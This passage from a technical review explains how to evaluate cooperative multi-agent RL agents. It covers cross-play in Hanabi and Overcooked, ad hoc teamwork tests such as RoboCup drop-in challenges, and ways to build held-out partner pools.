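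Varying the network as well as the seed can change the result even more. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), ten SAD agents that differed only in seed averaged 14.12 in cross-play, compared with 2.52 in the study that also varied the network. Adding other-play lowered the 14.12 to 11.35, each with a standard error of about 0.9. Other details of training also differed between the two studies, so the network designs may not explain the whole gap. A cross-play score for SAD can't be interpreted unless the evaluator says what varied between runs. Independent designers would rarely choose identical networks, so a pool of agents with different networks is closer to the situation cross-play is meant to imitate.

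### Close to the maximum in Hanabi

Hanabi agents of the same kind have since come close to the maximum score of 25 in cross-play, though some shuffles of the deck make 25 impossible. In off-belief learning, a method from 2021, an agent at first interprets its partner's past moves as if they were random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. The agent then refines its play in fixed stages. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) measured a score of 24.2 for this method in both self-play and cross-play.

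Later methods need less knowledge of the game. Other-play works only if the designer can list the game's symmetries. Muglich and colleagues let each simulated developer learn its own, and they broaden the definition to include any relabelling that turns good policies into other good policies. For example, one pair of matching actions may earn 1 point at once and another pair 1 point a step later. Swapping the pairs changes the course of the game, so it is not a strict symmetry, but the total score stays the same. Five agents trained with a standard algorithm, PPO, averaged 4.02 in cross-play, but their median was only 0.12 because a few pairs cooperated well and most scored almost nothing. Other-play with all 120 colour arrangements raised the average to 8.61, and other-play with 11 learned relabellings raised it to 21.64.

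Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that PPO needs no such addition in Hanabi. They gave agents an unusually large bonus during training for keeping their choices random. In the test, the agents always took their preferred action. Their cross-play was close to perfect and better than all earlier specialised methods achieved. Forkel and colleagues also proved, for an idealised form of training, that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats symmetrical options alike. That policy may be a bad one. In Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, agents trained with a bonus large enough to make all runs agree played very poorly.

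Given these results, a developer who compares a new method with PPO should first tune PPO's randomness bonus for cross-play, since a setting chosen for self-play may make PPO too easy to beat.

### How predictable training inflates the score

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) explicitly defines zero-shot coordination as the ability to work with new partners from the same algorithm. A high cross-play score can therefore mean either that agents cope with different conventions or just that most training runs arrive at the same one.

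Suppose a game has several incompatible conventions, a pair earns 1 if its conventions match and 0 otherwise, and a share $p_k$ of training runs adopts convention $k$. The expected cross-play score is

$$\sum_k p_k^2.$$

With nine equally likely levers, the average cross-play score is 1/9, as before. If 90% of runs adopt one of two conventions, it is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. Every agent in the pool still scores 0 with anyone who uses the other convention, so the high average doesn't show that the agents cooperate well with strangers. Another method whose runs split evenly between the two conventions would score 0.5, although its agents are no less flexible. The difference of 0.32 reflects only how predictable the convention is from one training run to the next.

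Small pools make this worse because the rarer convention may never appear. In the 90–10 example, the chance that every run adopts the common convention is 28% in a pool of 12, 59% in a pool of five and 73% in a pool of three. When that happens, the measured score is a perfect 1. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that the agent R3D2 does as well in cross-play as in self-play. That result is based on three seeds, although the paper also tests R3D2 with agents from other methods.

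Yu and colleagues found direct evidence that similarity drives the score. They paired 30 Hanabi agents in all 900 combinations and calculated how often the test partner would have made the same move as the agent's training partner. The correlation between this rate and the pair's score was 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the training method.

An evaluator can look for rival conventions within the matrix. If the off-diagonal scores form two clusters, one near the self-play score and one near zero, the average describes neither. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a measure of compatibility that makes such groups easy to find. For runs $i$ and $j$,

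$$s_{ij}=\frac{J_{ij}+J_{ji}}{J_{ii}+J_{jj}}.$$

The normalized cross-play score is 1 when agents do as well with each other as with their own partners, and 0 when they earn no reward together. Ni and colleagues use this score to sort agents into groups and train a specialist partner for each group. An evaluator can also count the groups to estimate how many conventions a training method produces.

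The cross-play matrix cannot show how agents would do with a partner whose convention none of the runs adopted. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, give the example of Overcooked agents that all walk clockwise round the kitchen. Their cross-play scores would be excellent, but a partner who walked the other way would block them. Finding this weakness requires testing the agents with partners from a different source.

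### Partners trained by other methods

Lucas and Allen proposed a score for this purpose. If $P_A$ is the distribution of policies that method $A$ produces, the ordinary cross-play score draws both players from $P_A$. The inter-algorithm score draws the partner from the other methods in the pool:

$$\text{XP}_{\text{inter}}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P_A,\;\sigma\sim P_B,\;B\neq A}\big[J(\pi,\sigma)\big].$$

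The Any-Play paper tested 128 Hanabi agents from nine training methods, with every pair playing 2,500 games, almost 41 million in all. Two of the methods used the paper's own technique, Any-Play, in which one agent learns many distinct styles of play while its partner learns to recognise and accommodate them. The last column below counts only partners from three methods, including SAD itself, that were not designed for play with unfamiliar partners.

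| Method | Self-play | Same method | Other methods | Methods not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Of nine methods, off-belief learning scores highest when its agents play with agents from other runs of the same method, and lowest when they play with agents from other methods. Its runs agree almost perfectly on a way of playing that no other method shares. Adding other-play to SAD with the auxiliary task raises its score by 4.4 points with same-method partners but not with partners from other methods. Across the nine methods, the correlation between same-method and other-method scores was only 0.24, so a same-method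 score is a poor guide to how an agent will do with partners of unknown origin.

A weakness of the inter-algorithm score is that it depends on which methods are in the pool. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 74 were built on SAD. Adding close relatives of a method to the pool would probably raise that method's score, and scores from different pools are not comparable. The published errors of about 0.01 reflect only variation in the cards dealt. They don't account for the choice of pool or the small number of runs, which was only five for off-belief learning.

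Lucas and Allen added the last column because they feared that a pool full of methods designed to play with strangers would favour other such methods. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) uses the same one-sided test, pairing each agent with 40 partners not trained to play with strangers. This test rewards different behaviour from ordinary cross-play. In the lever game, these partners each pull some 1-point lever, never the odd one. An agent that pulls the odd lever therefore scores 0 with them, while one that pulls any other lever averages 1/9. In ordinary cross-play, the first agent scores 0.9 and the second 1/9. The right test depends on whether the partner's designer is also trying to accommodate strangers.

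### What the designers may agree on

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that the original zero-shot coordination problem doesn't specify how much two designers must have in common to count as using the same method. The paper began with a flaw in other-play, whose proof assumes that there is only one best policy.

In a counterexample from Treutlein and colleagues, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and after the first round each sees what the other did. Without shared labels, both have to choose at random at first. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan earns 0.5 on average, and other-play does not favor either one. Some training runs therefore produce agents that repeat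 and others produce agents that switch, and a repeater paired with a switcher averages −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this kind of conflict may explain the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for SAD with other-play.

Treutlein and colleagues also found a remedy, in which each designer trains several policies and keeps the one that ranks highest under a shared scoring function, such as a neural network with fixed random weights. They proved that this solves the problem in which designers share an algorithm but no labels. However, agreeing on a random network means agreeing on an arbitrary convention in advance, which zero-shot coordination was meant to rule out. A rule such as "repeat what worked" seems more acceptable because strangers might think of it independently.

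Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter problem, in which designers may share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, and they give no formal definition.

This affects cross-play scores because runs in the same laboratory normally share code, settings and labels. A program that always pulls the first lever on its list would get a perfect cross-play score. Treutlein and colleagues prevent this by applying a random symmetry to each agent before pairing it, which relabels the levers and would cut that program's score to 1/9. But relabelling does not expose an agreed tie-breaking rule. To detect one, different teams would have to write the program from a description of the idea.

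Few evaluators have the resources for this, so Wolski and colleagues imitated it. They trained other-play agents for Yokai with 22 versions of a program, varying the type of network, the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights and other details. Eleven versions played well enough to keep. Their agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This supports the usual practice of changing only the seed, but the experiment covered one method in one game, and one team chose all the variations. The large differences among SAD scores in Hanabi are also a reason not to generalise from this result.

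### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar kitchens

A low cross-play score is also ambiguous. The two agents may follow incompatible conventions, or one may lead the other into a situation the other never saw in training. *OvercookedV2* separates these causes with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two numbered bulbs, and whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal. Bob sees the bulb and guesses. Alice cannot send a misleading signal, so the players need no convention. Bobs trained in self-play still failed with other Alices because they had seen only the bulbs their own partner used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

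To find out which cause matters in Overcooked, the researchers trained ten agents per kitchen normally and ten with altered starting positions. They paired the agents in the second group with one another, saved every tenth position from those games, and started later training episodes from the saved positions. They repeated this ten times during training. Each agent still trained only with itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention.

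| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play with varied starts | Cross-play with varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play improved greatly in the last three kitchens, and complete failures disappeared in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The researchers conclude that most of the failures came from unfamiliar positions and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. The evidence for the first claim is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 to 8. Gaps of 71 and 44 remain in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, so conventions may still play a part there. The saved positions also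 came from games among the agents that later met in the test, so the experiment diagnoses the failures well but doesn't prove that the agents would coordinate with agents outside that group.

The first two kitchens have almost no gap even with ordinary training, so high cross-play scores there show little. Before using a game to test coordination, it is worth checking that ordinary self-play agents fail in it. Hayler and colleagues had to make the payoffs of a miniature Hanabi symmetrical before it posed a coordination problem.

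Evaluators can check whether an unfamiliar position is causing trouble without retraining the agents. They can take a position in which two separately trained agents got stuck and let each agent continue from there with its own training partner. If an agent remains stuck, the position itself is a problem for it, and the failure can be explained without a clash of conventions.

The researchers then built kitchens in which conventions should matter. In one, Grounded Coordination Simple, only one cook can see which recipe to make. That cook can take a penalty to press a button that shows the recipe to both, or signal it without a penalty through a private code, such as leaving an ingredient on a counter. Ordinary agents scored 154 in self-play and −55 in cross-play, where they kept delivering the wrong dish. Varied starts raised the cross-play score only to −17, and other-play raised it to 4.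 Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with many self-play agents and earlier versions of them, had the highest cross-play score, 46, although it scored only 64 in self-play.

Muglich and colleagues tested their learned symmetries in the same kitchen, and their result shows why the gap should not replace the cross-play score. The gap shrank from about 156 points to 12, mostly because self-play fell from 162 to 28. Cross-play rose only from 6.7 to 15.8. The initial gap is also far from the −55 in *OvercookedV2*, although both describe ordinary self-play agents. Muglich and colleagues used five agents and found that pairs were either highly compatible or incompatible, so a few lucky matches could account for much of the difference.

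If unfamiliar positions cause many failures, training in more varied kitchens should help even without more varied partners. Jha and colleagues tested this with a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. They trained agents only in self-play, using new kitchens throughout but never the five original ones. In cross-play on those five, these agents outscored agents that had trained there, including those trained with fictitious co-play. To rule out the clockwise problem, Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods. In a simulation where developers gradually switch to whichever method earns more, developers moved towards theirs.

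They then tested all the agents in 100 new kitchens. The agents trained with fictitious co-play in a single kitchen scored 0, as did those trained with E3T, the leading method for one kitchen at a time. These zeros are probably weak evidence about conventions, because an agent that has memorised where to walk in one kitchen may be unable to cook in another even with its own partner. A self-play score in each new kitchen would show whether this was the reason. Extra training in one of the original kitchens made Jha and colleagues' agents better partners there but worse ones in the 100 new kitchens, so the choice of kitchens changed the ranking. Which agent is better therefore depends on whether the developer knows in advance where it will work.

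## Ad hoc teamwork in unfamiliar teams

Cross-play scores describe training methods, but in practice people often need to choose which of two finished agents to add to an existing team that nobody will redesign. A 2010 paper by Stone and colleagues gives the examples of rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake from different parts of the world, and a trading program that must work with older programs nobody can alter. The paper also proposes a way to test candidates for such teams.

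### Replacing one member of a working team

The evaluator needs a set of tasks, a pool of possible teammates, a score $s$ for how well a team performs a task, and a minimum acceptable score $s_{\min}$. To compare two candidates, $a_0$ and $a_1$, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Draw a task $d$ at random.
2. Draw a team $B$ of at least two agents from the pool whose expected score is at least $s_{\min}$.
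3. Remove one member, $b$, at random.
4. Put $a_0$ in the empty place and record the team's score on the task, then do the same with $a_1$.
5. Repeat with new tasks and teams, and add up the scores for each candidate.

The candidate with the higher total is the better teammate for those tasks and that pool. On average, the difference per draw is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{d,B,b}\big[s(B_{-b}\cup\{a_0\},d)-s(B_{-b}\cup\{a_1\},d)\big],$$

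where $B_{-b}$ is the team without its removed member. Both candidates join the same teams for the same tasks, so a lucky draw helps both. They may know the pool in advance, or at least its limits (for example, that no teammate moves faster than 2 metres per second), but not which teammates they are about to join.

The minimum score guarantees that someone can fill the empty place well, because the removed member did. If the team then does badly with a candidate, the teammates can't be the only cause. Without a minimum score, many draws would produce teams so weak that they score the same with any newcomer, and others would favour whichever candidate can do the whole job alone.

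However, the condition applies to the full team, so meeting it is weak evidence about the members who remain. Suppose a pool contains an idle cook and a cook who can run the kitchen alone. Together they reach the minimum, but in half the draws the evaluator removes the capable cook, and the agent being tested has to cook alone. Two control runs can reveal such cases. The first puts an idle agent in the empty place, and if the team does as well as before, it doesn't matter who fills that place. The second puts the original member beside idle teammates, and if the result is still as good, the task doesn't need a team.

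In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) used the procedure to test agents that must recognise which of several known teams they have joined. They scored each newcomer on a scale where 0 matches an agent that acts at random and 1 matches the original member. Such a scale can give a weak newcomer a high score when random play is very bad. In one set of foraging tasks, teams took 9 steps on average with the original member, 34 with a newcomer and 412 with the random agent. The newcomer scored 0.94 even though its team needed almost four times as many steps as the original team.

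### Teammates who are not expecting a stranger

Unlike partners in zero-shot coordination, teammates in ad hoc teamwork may not expect to work with strangers. They may have any habits and may not even know they are on a team, and the newcomer may have time to learn about them.

The lever game shows the difference if the players repeat it for ten rounds and see each other's choices. Suppose the teammate always pulls the same 1-point lever. An agent that always pulls the odd lever still earns nothing, but one that picks a 1-point lever at random in the first round and then copies the teammate's last choice averages 9.1 points over the ten rounds.

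Two such copying agents would average only 1.1 points together because, unless they happen to match in the first round, each keeps moving to the lever the other has just left. A pool of teammates with fixed habits therefore can't show how an agent will do with teammates that also adapt. To test this, *ConventionPlay* (2026) adds partners that have learned to respond to only some of the possible conventions, so the agent must try out conventions to find one its partner supports. Software libraries such as *JaxAHT* (2026) now supply sets of hand-written, trained and human-derived teammates.

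### Skill and teamwork in robot soccer

RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, began staging large tests of this kind in 2013. In its drop-in player challenges, research groups each contribute one or two players, and the organisers mix them into teams of unfamiliar players. The main score is a player's average goal difference, the goals its teams score minus the goals they concede.

The first drop-in player challenges had too few games to rank the players reliably. In *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*, MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues (2014) replayed two simulated contests with the same programs but many more games. One contest had ten groups and only four games. When it was replayed over 630 games, the winner fell to fourth and a player that had tied for seventh rose to second. In the other, which had nine groups, the last-placed player rose to third when the number of games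 increased from seven to 4,200. The replays ran on different computers, which may have changed how some players behaved.

Physical robots can't play thousands of games. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) reports that goal differences in a simulated league settled only after about half of all possible team pairings had been played. The physical league played 19 games with 27 entrants in 2015. Its organisers therefore added human judges, who scored each robot's teamwork from 0 to 10 and were told to disregard individual skill. In the 2013 contest between six groups, the judges' scores and the goal differences gave the same first, fifth and sixth places. The judges may have failed to disregard skill, or the groups with the best players may also have built the best teammates.

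More games reduce the noise, but they don't separate skill from teamwork. A fast robot with a strong kick improves almost any team, even if it gets in the others' way. Groups that did well in RoboCup's ordinary competition, where each group designed its whole team, also tended to do well in the drop-in challenges. In *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, MacAlpine and Stone (2017) therefore tried to subtract skill from the score.

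They first have a team made up entirely of copies of agent $a$ play a team of copies of agent $b$. The average goal difference, $\text{relSkill}(a,b)$, stands for the difference in skill. They predict the result of a mixed game by averaging this number over all pairs of opposing players. Over all possible games the other players' contributions cancel, and with $N$ agents in the contest and $K$ on each team,

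$$\text{skill}(a)=\frac{1}{K(N-1)}\sum_{b\neq a}\text{relSkill}(a,b),\qquad \text{teamwork}(a)=\text{dropin}(a)-\text{skill}(a),$$

where $\text{dropin}(a)$ is the agent's average goal difference in mixed games. The formula divides by $K$ because the agent is only one of $K$ players on its side.

To check the method, MacAlpine and Stone built ten simulated players whose skill and teamwork they knew. The players had five different top walking speeds. At each speed, one player left the ball to a teammate who was closer, and the other went for the ball anyway unless the teammate was a copy of itself. For each pair of speeds, teams of copies played 100 games. The fastest player beat the other four by 0.24, 0.78, 1.36 and 1.73 goals on average. The contest contained two players of each speed, so the fastest player's skill was $2\times 4.11/(5\times 9)=0.183$. The ten players then played ten games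 in each of the 126 possible divisions into two teams of five.

| Top speed | Skill | Goal difference, good teammate | Goal difference, poor teammate | Teamwork score, good teammate | Teamwork score, poor teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.183 | 0.204 | 0.109 | 0.021 | −0.074 |
| 90% | 0.110 | 0.123 | −0.018 | 0.013 | −0.128 |
| 80% | 0.000 | 0.087 | −0.101 | 0.087 | −0.101 |
| 70% | −0.118 | 0.017 | −0.169 | 0.135 | −0.051 |
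| 60% | −0.174 | −0.055 | −0.196 | 0.119 | −0.022 |

By goal difference, the fastest poor teammate ranks above three of the five good ones. The teamwork score ranks all five good teammates above all five poor ones, but only narrowly. The lowest good teammate scores 0.013 and the highest poor one scores −0.022, a gap smaller than the error of as much as 0.05 in goal differences from half of the games. The comparison at equal speed is more convincing, because the good teammate leads by at least 0.09 every time.

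The teamwork score also favours weak players. In a second contest with a wider range of speeds, a good teammate limited to 40% speed got by far the highest score, 0.44, and a poor teammate at 50% speed ranked above three good ones. This is probably because four stronger teammates can cover for one slow player, but nobody can do so in a team of five slow players. Games between copies would therefore exaggerate how much a weak player should hurt a mixed team. MacAlpine and Stone correct this by adding reference players with the same teamwork but different speeds. They fit a curve to the reference players' scores and measure every other player's score relative to it.

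The second correction can matter more than the first. When MacAlpine and Stone applied the method to ten programs from the 2015 challenge, one weak entrant, HfutEngine3D, ranked first for teamwork before the second correction and eighth after it. Its skill level fell in a wide gap between those of the two weakest reference players, so its final score depends on the curve's shape where there are no data. Adding the reference players made 378,378 different games possible. MacAlpine and Stone played 1,000 of them and estimated the results of the rest with a linear model of each player's strength and of how each pair of players performs as teammates and as opponents.

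Their own group's player, UT Austin Villa, came first on goal difference and after both corrections. They had also built the reference players, so a contest with another group's reference players would be a useful check. The players' behavior gives some support for the result, since UT Austin Villa's player avoids running into teammates and most of the low-scoring players got in their teammates' way when going for the ball.

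A team of copies can also do well because its members share private conventions, which the method counts as skill and subtracts. The teamwork score therefore resembles the gap between self-play and cross-play, and it has the same weakness as a target, because a developer could raise it by making an agent play worse with its own copies. Reporting the score beside the uncorrected goal difference is safer. When one agent can attempt the task alone, as language models often can, its solo result is a control that shared conventions can't inflate.

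### A good start or a quick learner

An average over many episodes also doesn't show whether the agent learned anything about its teammates. An agent that earns 60 in every episode has the same average as one that climbs steadily from 20 to 100. The steady agent is better for a team that will soon disband, but the improving one is better if the team will stay together.

An evaluator can separate initial performance from adaptation by keeping the same teammate for many episodes, letting the agent keep its memory between them, and plotting the average return for each episode number. The first point measures initial performance, and the rise after it measures adaptation. The teammate's policy must stay fixed, or the rise may come from the teammate's learning. The rise may also come from the agent getting used to the environment, which the evaluator can check by changing the teammate halfway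 through. If the return drops and then recovers, the agent had learned something specific to the first teammate.

An agent may also adapt within the first episode, which this plot would miss. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) examined single episodes, using an agent that continually predicts its teammates' actions. After training, the agent's predictions became more accurate as an episode went on. This shows that it came to recognise its teammates, but only the return can show whether it used that knowledge well.

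Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, made adaptation the main subject of a test called ICRL4AHT. In-context reinforcement learning means that a model improves by reading the record of its recent actions and rewards, while its internal parameters stay the same. The test covers three such methods:

- Algorithm Distillation learns to imitate the whole course of another agent's training, from random play to expertise.
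- Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict what an expert would do, given a record of earlier play.
- A version of a method called AMAGO learns from the same records, but aims directly at a high return.

The models learned from records of play with 80 teammates trained by reinforcement learning. The test teammates were hand-written programs of four kinds. One follows the recipe, one keeps to its own part of the kitchen, one does a fixed job on an assembly line, and one does whatever looks most useful at the moment. In most of the situations that Jing and colleagues sampled, the hand-written programs chose different actions from the training teammates. Both tracks of the test use new teammates, one in familiar Overcooked kitchens and the other in new kitchens.

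| Mean return | New teammates, familiar kitchens | New teammates, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO version | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random player | 7.4 | 8.0 |

These averages mostly reflect the teammates. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable hand-written teammates earn about 40 points with almost any partner. The random player gets between 35 and 40 with them, and the first two learned methods get 40. With the two least capable kinds of teammate, both methods earn 0 in the same four kitchens. The methods differ clearly from random play only in the other two kitchens, doing better in one and worse in the other. Algorithm Distillation averages 5.5 in the first, compared with 0.2 for the random player. In the second it averages −7.9, because wrong deliveries lose points, while the random player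 averages 0.

The episode-by-episode returns are better evidence about adaptation, and they stayed almost flat over 100 episodes with the same teammate. Jing and colleagues also subtracted the mean return in the first 20 episodes from the mean in the last 20, and the differences were small for every method. This measure could miss fast learning, because an agent that adapted fully within five episodes would be at its best for 15 of the first 20, and the measure would show at most a quarter of its improvement. The standard models' memory held only about five episodes, so any learning would have had to be that fast. But the episode-by-episode returns show no early jump, and models with up to 20 times as much memory improved only modestly in the hardest kitchen. Larger models and direct access to the teammate's actions did not produce clear adaptation either.

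The flat curves are therefore good evidence that these methods adapt poorly to new teammates in this game, but it is less clear how much they could have gained. Jing and colleagues kept only training teammates that had reached a mean return of at least 20, which works like the minimum-competence condition. But some of their hand-written teammates can block narrow passages or hoard ingredients, and a return of zero with one of those may be weak evidence of the newcomer's ability. Training an agent specifically for each test teammate would show how much there was to gain. When they tested the first two methods with unseen teammates of the same kind as in training, returns were somewhat better but still didn't rise much over the episodes.

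### Filling several places at once

The replace-one procedure tests one newcomer, but a company may send several of its robots to a warehouse where another company's robots already work. Wang and colleagues call this N-agent ad hoc teamwork, in which the agents under test fill $N$ of the $M$ places on a team and unfamiliar agents fill the rest.

One might expect that a good newcomer can simply be copied into every free place. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample in which three players each choose 0 or 1 and win if exactly one of them chooses 1. The strangers choose 1 a third of the time. A single newcomer wins with probability 4/9 whatever it does, so a replace-one test ranks all agents as equal. With two places to fill, their results differ:

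| Agents under test | Wins with one place | Wins with two places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 4/9 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Always choose 0 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 0.39 |
| Choose 1 a third of the time | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0.44 |
| Designed together: one chooses 0, the other 1 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 0.56 |

The pair designed together wins whenever the stranger chooses 0. No policy copied into both places can do better than 4/9, because one agent has to take the other role.

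The last column is the measure that Wang and colleagues use, the M-N score. If $\bar R_N$ is the team's mean return with $N$ agents under test, then

$$\text{M-N score}=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{N=1}^{M-1}\bar R_N.$$

The evaluation used 128 episodes for each value of $N$, in a pursuit game with three predators and in four StarCraft battles with teams of three to ten. Agents trained to fill a varying number of places on the team performed well more consistently than copies of an agent trained as the only newcomer, though the copies found good solutions in some tasks. All the results were lower with teammates from new training runs than with the teammates the agents had trained with.

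The average gives every value of $N$ the same weight. In a team of ten, the agents under test are the majority in four of the nine cases, and in one of those there is only one stranger. An agent that relies on its own conventions could therefore get a respectable M-N score and still fail as the only newcomer. Reporting the return for each $N$ would reveal this. A developer who knows how many of its robots will usually be present can weight the cases to match.

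### When the team should change

All these scores assume that the existing team is pursuing the right goal, so they count helping the team as success. Stone and colleagues make this assumption explicit when they say that the members' interests are perfectly aligned. Suppose a warehouse crew stacks boxes in front of the fire exits because it saves time, and the score counts boxes moved. A newcomer that joins in will outscore one that keeps the exits clear. More draws from the same pool can't reveal this problem, so the evaluator has to measure blocked exits separately.

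A team may also have the right goal but poor habits. In one set of pursuit tasks run by Ribeiro and colleagues, teams took 42 steps on average with their original member and 19 with a newcomer. The results varied so much that the researchers don't treat the difference as significant, but the example shows why matching the original member may be too low a standard for the newcomer.

An agent can also help by changing what its teammates do. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which a teacher and a learner take turns playing a slot machine with three arms and share the winnings. The teacher knows what each arm pays on average. The learner can't reach the best arm, and always picks whichever of the other two has paid more on average so far.

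Suppose the best arm always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the third always gives 0.3. The learner has tried the second arm once, got 0, and now keeps pulling the third. If each agent has one turn left and the teacher pulls the best arm, their total is 1.3. If the teacher pulls the second arm instead, it gives up 0.2 on average, but there is an 80% chance that the learner sees a reward of 1 and switches to that arm. This raises the expected total to 1.5, and the gain is larger when more turns remain.

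With a teammate that can't learn, the same lesson lowers the expected total from 1.3 to 1.1. A test with fixed teammates, like ICRL4AHT, therefore penalises an agent for trying to improve them. To credit such improvement, an evaluator needs teammates that learn and episodes long enough for a lesson to raise the total. The evaluator can also put the original member back after the newcomer leaves and compare the team's return with its return before the newcomer joined. A higher return would mean that the team had learned better habits from the newcomer, while a lower one would mean that it had adapted to a partner it no longer has.

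## Building held-out partners and adjusting for their skill

An agent's score in a pair or a larger team depends on the partners in the evaluator's pool. Agents from other laboratories are hard to get in large numbers, so most evaluators build their own held-out partners and average the agent's results over them, usually with equal weights. The average is useful only if the pool represents the partners the agent will meet in use. It may also need a correction for partner skill, because some partners are so limited that no agent could score well with them.

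### Where test partners come from

The simplest partner is a script. *PopGen* (2026), a study of how to generate training partners, tests agents with four scripts per game. In Overcooked, one script only loads onions, another only fetches dishes and serves, a third loads onions and starts the pot but never serves, and the last waits at the pot until the soup is ready. In a hunting game, one script chases only stags, which it can't catch without its partner's help. Scripts make failures easy to interpret. If an agent earns nothing with the cook who never serves, it probably hasn't learned to take over the serving. But someone has to write each script by hand, which is difficult in complicated games.

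Evaluators can also use agents trained with other algorithms as partners, as in the "held-out cross-play" of *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026). Adding checkpoints, which are weaker versions of these agents saved partway through training, gives a range of skill with almost no extra computation.

Running one algorithm many times adds less variety than one might expect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, looked at Overcooked agents that one method had produced with different seeds, settings and network designs, and found that they had learned similar behaviours. Their toolkit therefore gives each partner a preference of its own, such as a dislike of picking up onions. It builds a test set in five steps:

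1. Draw a preference at random. The partner's reward is the game's reward $r$ plus a bonus or penalty for certain events, $r_w=r+\sum_k w_k\phi_k$, where $\phi_k$ is 1 when event $k$ happens and $w_k$ is its weight. Taking an onion from the dispenser, for example, can have a weight of −20, 0 or 10. At most three events have a weight other than 0.
2. Train two players together, one on $r_w$ and the other on the game's ordinary reward. The first becomes a candidate partner and the second its approximate best response.
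3. Repeat this to get up to 194 candidates, and discard any that can't complete a single delivery with its best response.
4. Count how often each event occurs in the play of each best response, and select the candidates whose best responses differ most.
5. For each selected candidate, add a checkpoint with which a best response earns about half as much. Then train best responses to all the partners in the final set.

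Most kitchens end up with 20 partners and two have 30. Each agent under test plays 50 episodes with every partner.

A partner that loses 20 points whenever it picks up an onion will leave that job to the other cook, so the method produces specialists much like the scripts in *PopGen* without anyone programming their movements. But it can only produce preferences about events on the designer's list. The list for Overcooked includes movement but not its direction, so nothing on it would make a partner always walk anticlockwise.

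### Different partners, same best response

Selecting partners by their best responses may seem roundabout when the evaluator could compare the partners directly. The reason is that partners who look different may demand the same thing of the agent. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, call two partners strategically equivalent if they have the same set of best responses. In their example, the agent chooses a row, the partner chooses a column, and both receive the number in the cell:

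| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A partner that always plays C and one that always plays E behave differently, but the best response to both is A. In a test set with one partner for each column, an agent that always plays A averages 2/3 and an agent that always plays B averages 1/3. Without the partner that plays E, both average 1/2, so the first agent's lead comes entirely from including two partners with the same best response.

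Duplicate partners are hard to spot by watching them play. Lauffer and colleagues analysed a short task in Coordination Ring, where two cooks must put an onion and a tomato in the same pot. Cooks can differ in which vegetable they fetch, which pot they use and how they walk round the counter. But all partners who play sensibly were equivalent, because the agent can see what its partner is doing and a single policy can respond to all of them. Hiding information can increase the number of distinct classes of partner. In another kitchen, where the tomato must enter the pot exactly one step before the onion, there were two classes when the cooks could see each other and six when the pot blocked their view.

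ZSC-Eval measures how much the best responses differ with a determinant. Let $\theta_i$ be the list of event counts for the best response to partner $i$. For a set $S$ of partners,

$$\text{BR-Div}(S)=\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j .$$

With two partners, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two lists span as vectors. With three, it is a squared volume. It is zero when one list is a multiple of another or a weighted sum of the others, including when two lists are identical.

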